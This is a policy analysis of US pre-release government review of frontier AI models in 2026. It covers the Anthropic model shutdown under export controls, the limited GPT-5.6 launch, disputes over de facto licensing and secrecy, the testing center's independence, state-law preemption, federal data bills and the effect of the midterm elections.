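On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked for a voluntary framework to give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Within the month, the government had shut down one company's leading models and delayed the full launch of another's.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
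| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its controls on Anthropic's models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
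| Early August | The administration completes the framework but does not publish it |

The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally stop companies from sending sensitive technology abroad. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut the models down for everyone late that Friday, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). An online service can't easily establish each user's nationality, so the order in practice banned the product.

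The order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, wrote that Amazon had told the administration about a "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) that made Mythos 5 a threat to national security. The White House worried that China might gain access to the model.

According to DW, the Commerce Department ended the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, deal with them and cooperate with the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). He did not explain how they had measured this. In AI research, alignment usually means that a model does what its developers or users intend.

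OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news" and said the company had planned to release the model to everyone. OpenAI cooperated but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026).

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believes the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) called the system "de facto" and pointed out that the public does not know which models it covers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues at more length that the administration now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. Conner sees the action against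 Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

An invented example shows why a threat can make a voluntary request hard to refuse. Suppose that delaying a launch would cost a developer $50 million, and a government shutdown would cost it $500 million. If the developer thinks refusal carries a 20% chance of a shutdown, the expected cost of refusing is:

0.20 × $500 million = $100 million

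The developer agrees to the delay. If the chance were 5%, refusing the same request would cost it only $25 million on average, and it would launch on time. Officials therefore don't need to issue a threat, as long as companies remember what happened to Anthropic.

The administration's main defense is the text of the order, which states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security supports the legal part of this defense, arguing that the president could not have created a compulsory permit without an existing law or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would have quickly blocked an attempt. The administration can also argue that the danger from Mythos was real. Conner accepts that the controls may have been legitimate and that another president might have used them.

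Still, the label "voluntary" is hard to defend for GPT-5.6. OpenAI changed its launch plans because the government asked, and opened the model to the public only after the government agreed. Some of Trump's natural allies reached the same conclusion as Conner. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the program an involuntary preapproval regime. Before Trump signed the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, warned that officials who vet models can demand other concessions from companies that need approval to earn money.

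In some ways developers are worse off than they would be under an ordinary licensing law. Such a law would normally tell them what they had to prove, how long the review could take and how to appeal. De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but proposes judging the framework by whether outsiders can answer five questions:

- What makes a model subject to review?
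- How long can the review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
- Who gets early access, and how do officials choose them?
- How can a developer challenge a decision?
- What will the public learn, and when?

De Mooy would have a model go on sale automatically at the end of the period unless the government cited a specific legal power to stop it. That would matter a great deal to developers, since a 30-day limit is of little use to them if officials can ask for more time. It would also help the universities, hospitals and banks that build services on these models and lost access to Anthropic's without warning.

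### Whether the center can be independent

Cruz charged in 2024 that "members of big tech" would run the institute with White House officials. The committee adopted an amendment from him that would have barred people linked to the largest technology companies from working on AI policy, Nextgov reported. The concern is reasonable because the center hires people who used to work for the companies it tests, and some of them may want to go back. The center also needs those companies' permission to see their unreleased models.

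A strict ban on hiring former AI company employees would have excluded many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. The center's recent history suggests that hiring a company's former employee does not guarantee that company any influence. Collin Burns lasted four days as director, partly because the White House disliked his former employer, Anthropic. The Commerce Department then blocked Anthropic's best models. The center could still hire former employees and address the main conflict of interest by keeping them out of decisions about their old companies.

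Pressure from the administration now looks like the greater danger. Days after Trump signed the June order, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. The National Security Agency leads the group that designed the testing framework, so the center is one of several bodies involved. Outsiders can't tell how much the center's results count.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes the concentration of presidential power, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argued on the group's behalf that the government was choosing which companies could sell their products, and which customers could buy them, without oversight from Congress.

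The government refused on 30 October, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes them from the government's own index:

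| Records | Pages | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, cybersecurity law, internal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | National security, cybersecurity law, commercial secrets |

The government has a fair case for keeping some of this secret. The lists of partners came from companies' confidential customer lists, and foreign spies would want to know who has the newest models. Withholding the whole framework is harder to justify. For decades, export rules have told companies what strength of encryption or speed of computer requires a license, while the government has kept its methods of assessment classified. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing which capabilities lead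 to a review. As of early November, no court was known to have ruled on the government's reasons for secrecy.

The refusal came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The administration reportedly plans to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where some of them would answer to the National Cyber Director.

Some lawmakers want to move the center out of NIST. H.R. 9363 calls for a study of the idea, according to Transformer, and members of the House Science Committee have discussed the departments of Energy, State and War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). One argument is that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with issuing a warning about a profitable American product. The Energy Department also has supercomputers and experience with weapons secrets. But the president appoints the head of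 every department, so moving the center would not protect it from the White House. A fixed term for its director and a duty to publish at least a summary of each assessment would protect it more, but H.R. 9363 includes neither.

### From "safety" to "innovation" and "security"

In late 2024 Sen. Todd Young told Axios that he was "happy to call it something else" if a new name would win votes for the institute. Lutnick changed the name six months later. Sen. Todd Young's office (2026) advertised the center's "pro-innovation rebranding" when it announced the new bill in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*. Young also changed some of his own wording, from wanting AI to reflect "our democratic values" in 2024 to "American values" in 2026.

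People who mainly fear weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control have had some reason to accept the new name. Two sources familiar with the center told Transformer that it continued to test and study frontier models as it had under Biden. ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI support the 2026 Senate bill, which does not explicitly require the center to study safety. They seem to have decided that having a permanent testing body matters more than what Congress calls it.

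The change was larger for people concerned about discrimination, false information or the environment. Cruz had complained in 2024 that NIST's guidance on generative AI treated these as serious risks. He also won an amendment against federal guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way", Transformer reported at the time. The bill died, and Cruz failed to stop the institute. But a year later the administration adopted much of his view of what government advice on AI should leave out when the White House told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework.

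The center's work changed, but only some of the change came with the new name. The center kept testing for the most dangerous abilities after it was renamed in June 2025. The order to stop publishing the results came a year later, after the Mythos announcement had made them politically important. That order reduced the center's public value more than the loss of the word "safety" did.

### Tying the center to preemption

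Supporters of preemption, under which federal law would override state AI laws, say that different rules in each state make it harder for American companies to compete with China. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported this argument in 2025. A company that sells the same model in every state may have to meet the strictest state's requirements or build separate versions. Opponents reply that Congress has passed few AI rules of its own, so blocking state laws would leave people with little protection.

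Cruz backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the summer 2025 budget bill. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* recounts that senators shortened it to five years and tied it to federal broadband money, then removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. Republicans had been divided from the start. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had promised to remove the measure, and that opponents would need only a handful of Republican votes. Two sponsors of the Senate bill for the center, Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn, helped lead the opposition.

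The White House tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, according to *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025). In a letter opposing the plan, published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), lawmakers cited the 99–1 vote as a clear message from both parties. The final bill left preemption out. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he can't cancel a state law by himself.

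The draft Great American AI Act proposed suspending many state AI laws for three years in return for a permanent center and audits of large developers. Nextgov reports that state attorneys general could have asked for the auditors' reports, so states would have kept some access to information about the companies.

The two groups that had organized the 2024 letter agreed on the center but disagreed over what Congress should give up for it. ITI said it was "encouraged" by the draft and praised several parts of it, including the support for research and international standards. ARI criticized the draft, and its president, Brad Carson, argued that state laws are now a minimum level of protection and that the draft would turn them into a maximum.

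A House Democratic commission on AI also rejected the draft, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Two of the commission's three leaders had themselves sponsored bills for the center, Ted Lieu in 2024 and Valerie Foushee in 2026. According to Transformer, preemption left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress, and its sponsors began to move parts of it separately. Within weeks the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve H.R. 9363, which leaves most state AI laws in place.

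Supporters of preemption have good reason to keep trying to combine it with a permanent center. Preemption lost 99–1 without safeguards attached, and the center is one of the few things that many opponents of preemption want. But a combined bill needs votes from people who value the center enough to accept preemption, and in 2026 there were too few of them. The House committee's vote suggests that the center has more support on its own.

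### Who gains from federal data

Data release has caused much less conflict. The House committee approved the bill on AI-ready data unanimously, and the Great American AI Act also called for a list of federal datasets to publish first. Even Democrats unhappy with the committee's work did not object to the data bill. Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained in her office's statement *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026) that Republicans had blocked proposals on children's use of AI, data centers and community colleges, but she praised the bills that passed.

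The sponsors say that releasing data will help the United States compete by speeding up discoveries in fields such as farming, medicine and transport. They also say it will help small and medium businesses, which Young's office said often lack the data that large companies have. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has supported the bill partly for its plan to open public data.

The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Research grew when scientists got cheaper satellite images, but foreign companies can use public data as easily as American ones, as Huawei did with European weather records. Large companies also have more computers and staff to use free data. The American Action Forum proposed that the government also provide tools for cleaning and formatting the data, which would help small firms most because they have the fewest people to do that work.

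Unequal access to the newest AI models may soon be a bigger problem for small firms than a lack of data. De Mooy wrote in August that about 100 organizations had early access to these models, with no published rules for choosing them. A startup that could download every federal dataset would still be at a disadvantage if its larger rivals had weeks longer to work with the best model. The administration, which wants to open federal data, is also helping to create this disadvantage.

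Privacy, cost and use by rivals have mostly come up as reasons to amend the data bills rather than defeat them. The House committee added references to federal privacy laws, and the Senate bill would forbid data sharing with certain countries. Cost has received the least attention. Foster's complaint about unfunded bills applies here too, because neither the House data bill nor the Senate's plan for choosing datasets would give agencies money for the work. Members can vote for such a bill without deciding what else to cut, which may be one reason the House bill passed so easily.

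### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In the summer, Transformer had suggested that lawmakers might return to one part of the Great American AI Act after the elections. That part would keep the center within the Commerce Department but outside NIST, and have it license and oversee the auditors of AI developers.

Control of the committees will change first. Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Cantwell, its senior Democrat and a sponsor of the bill for the center, is in line to replace him. Lofgren is similarly in line to chair the House Science Committee. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills, but the bill for the center should get at least a Senate committee vote.

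Passing a law will be harder. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Congress can override a presidential veto only with two-thirds of both houses. A voluntary center has the best prospects, because many Republicans already support it and the administration uses it. Supporters of the MONITOR Act and other proposals for a federal regulator would be asking Trump to sign a law that binds companies he has so far preferred to deal with informally. Such a law would also give those companies published rules and a way to appeal, so some developers might now prefer it to the current arrangement.

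Congressional investigations do not need the president's signature. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions do not entitle an agency to withhold records from Congress, so a committee could demand the seven-page framework that Protect Democracy failed to get. In August, Conner called for hearings on the Anthropic and OpenAI episodes, in the next Congress if this one would not hold them. The administration could still claim executive privilege, a president's right to keep some advice confidential, and a court fight might last for months. Even so, members could question the center's current and former officials about what they found in Anthropic's models and whether anyone used those findings.

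The elections also change the bargaining over preemption. Republicans can no longer bring preemption to a vote by themselves in either house, but Trump can refuse to sign an AI bill that lacks it. Democrats may have to decide how much they would give up for binding rules on frontier developers. In June they would not accept a three-year suspension of state laws in return for audits and a permanent center, but some of them might if the bill also let a regulator stop a dangerous model.
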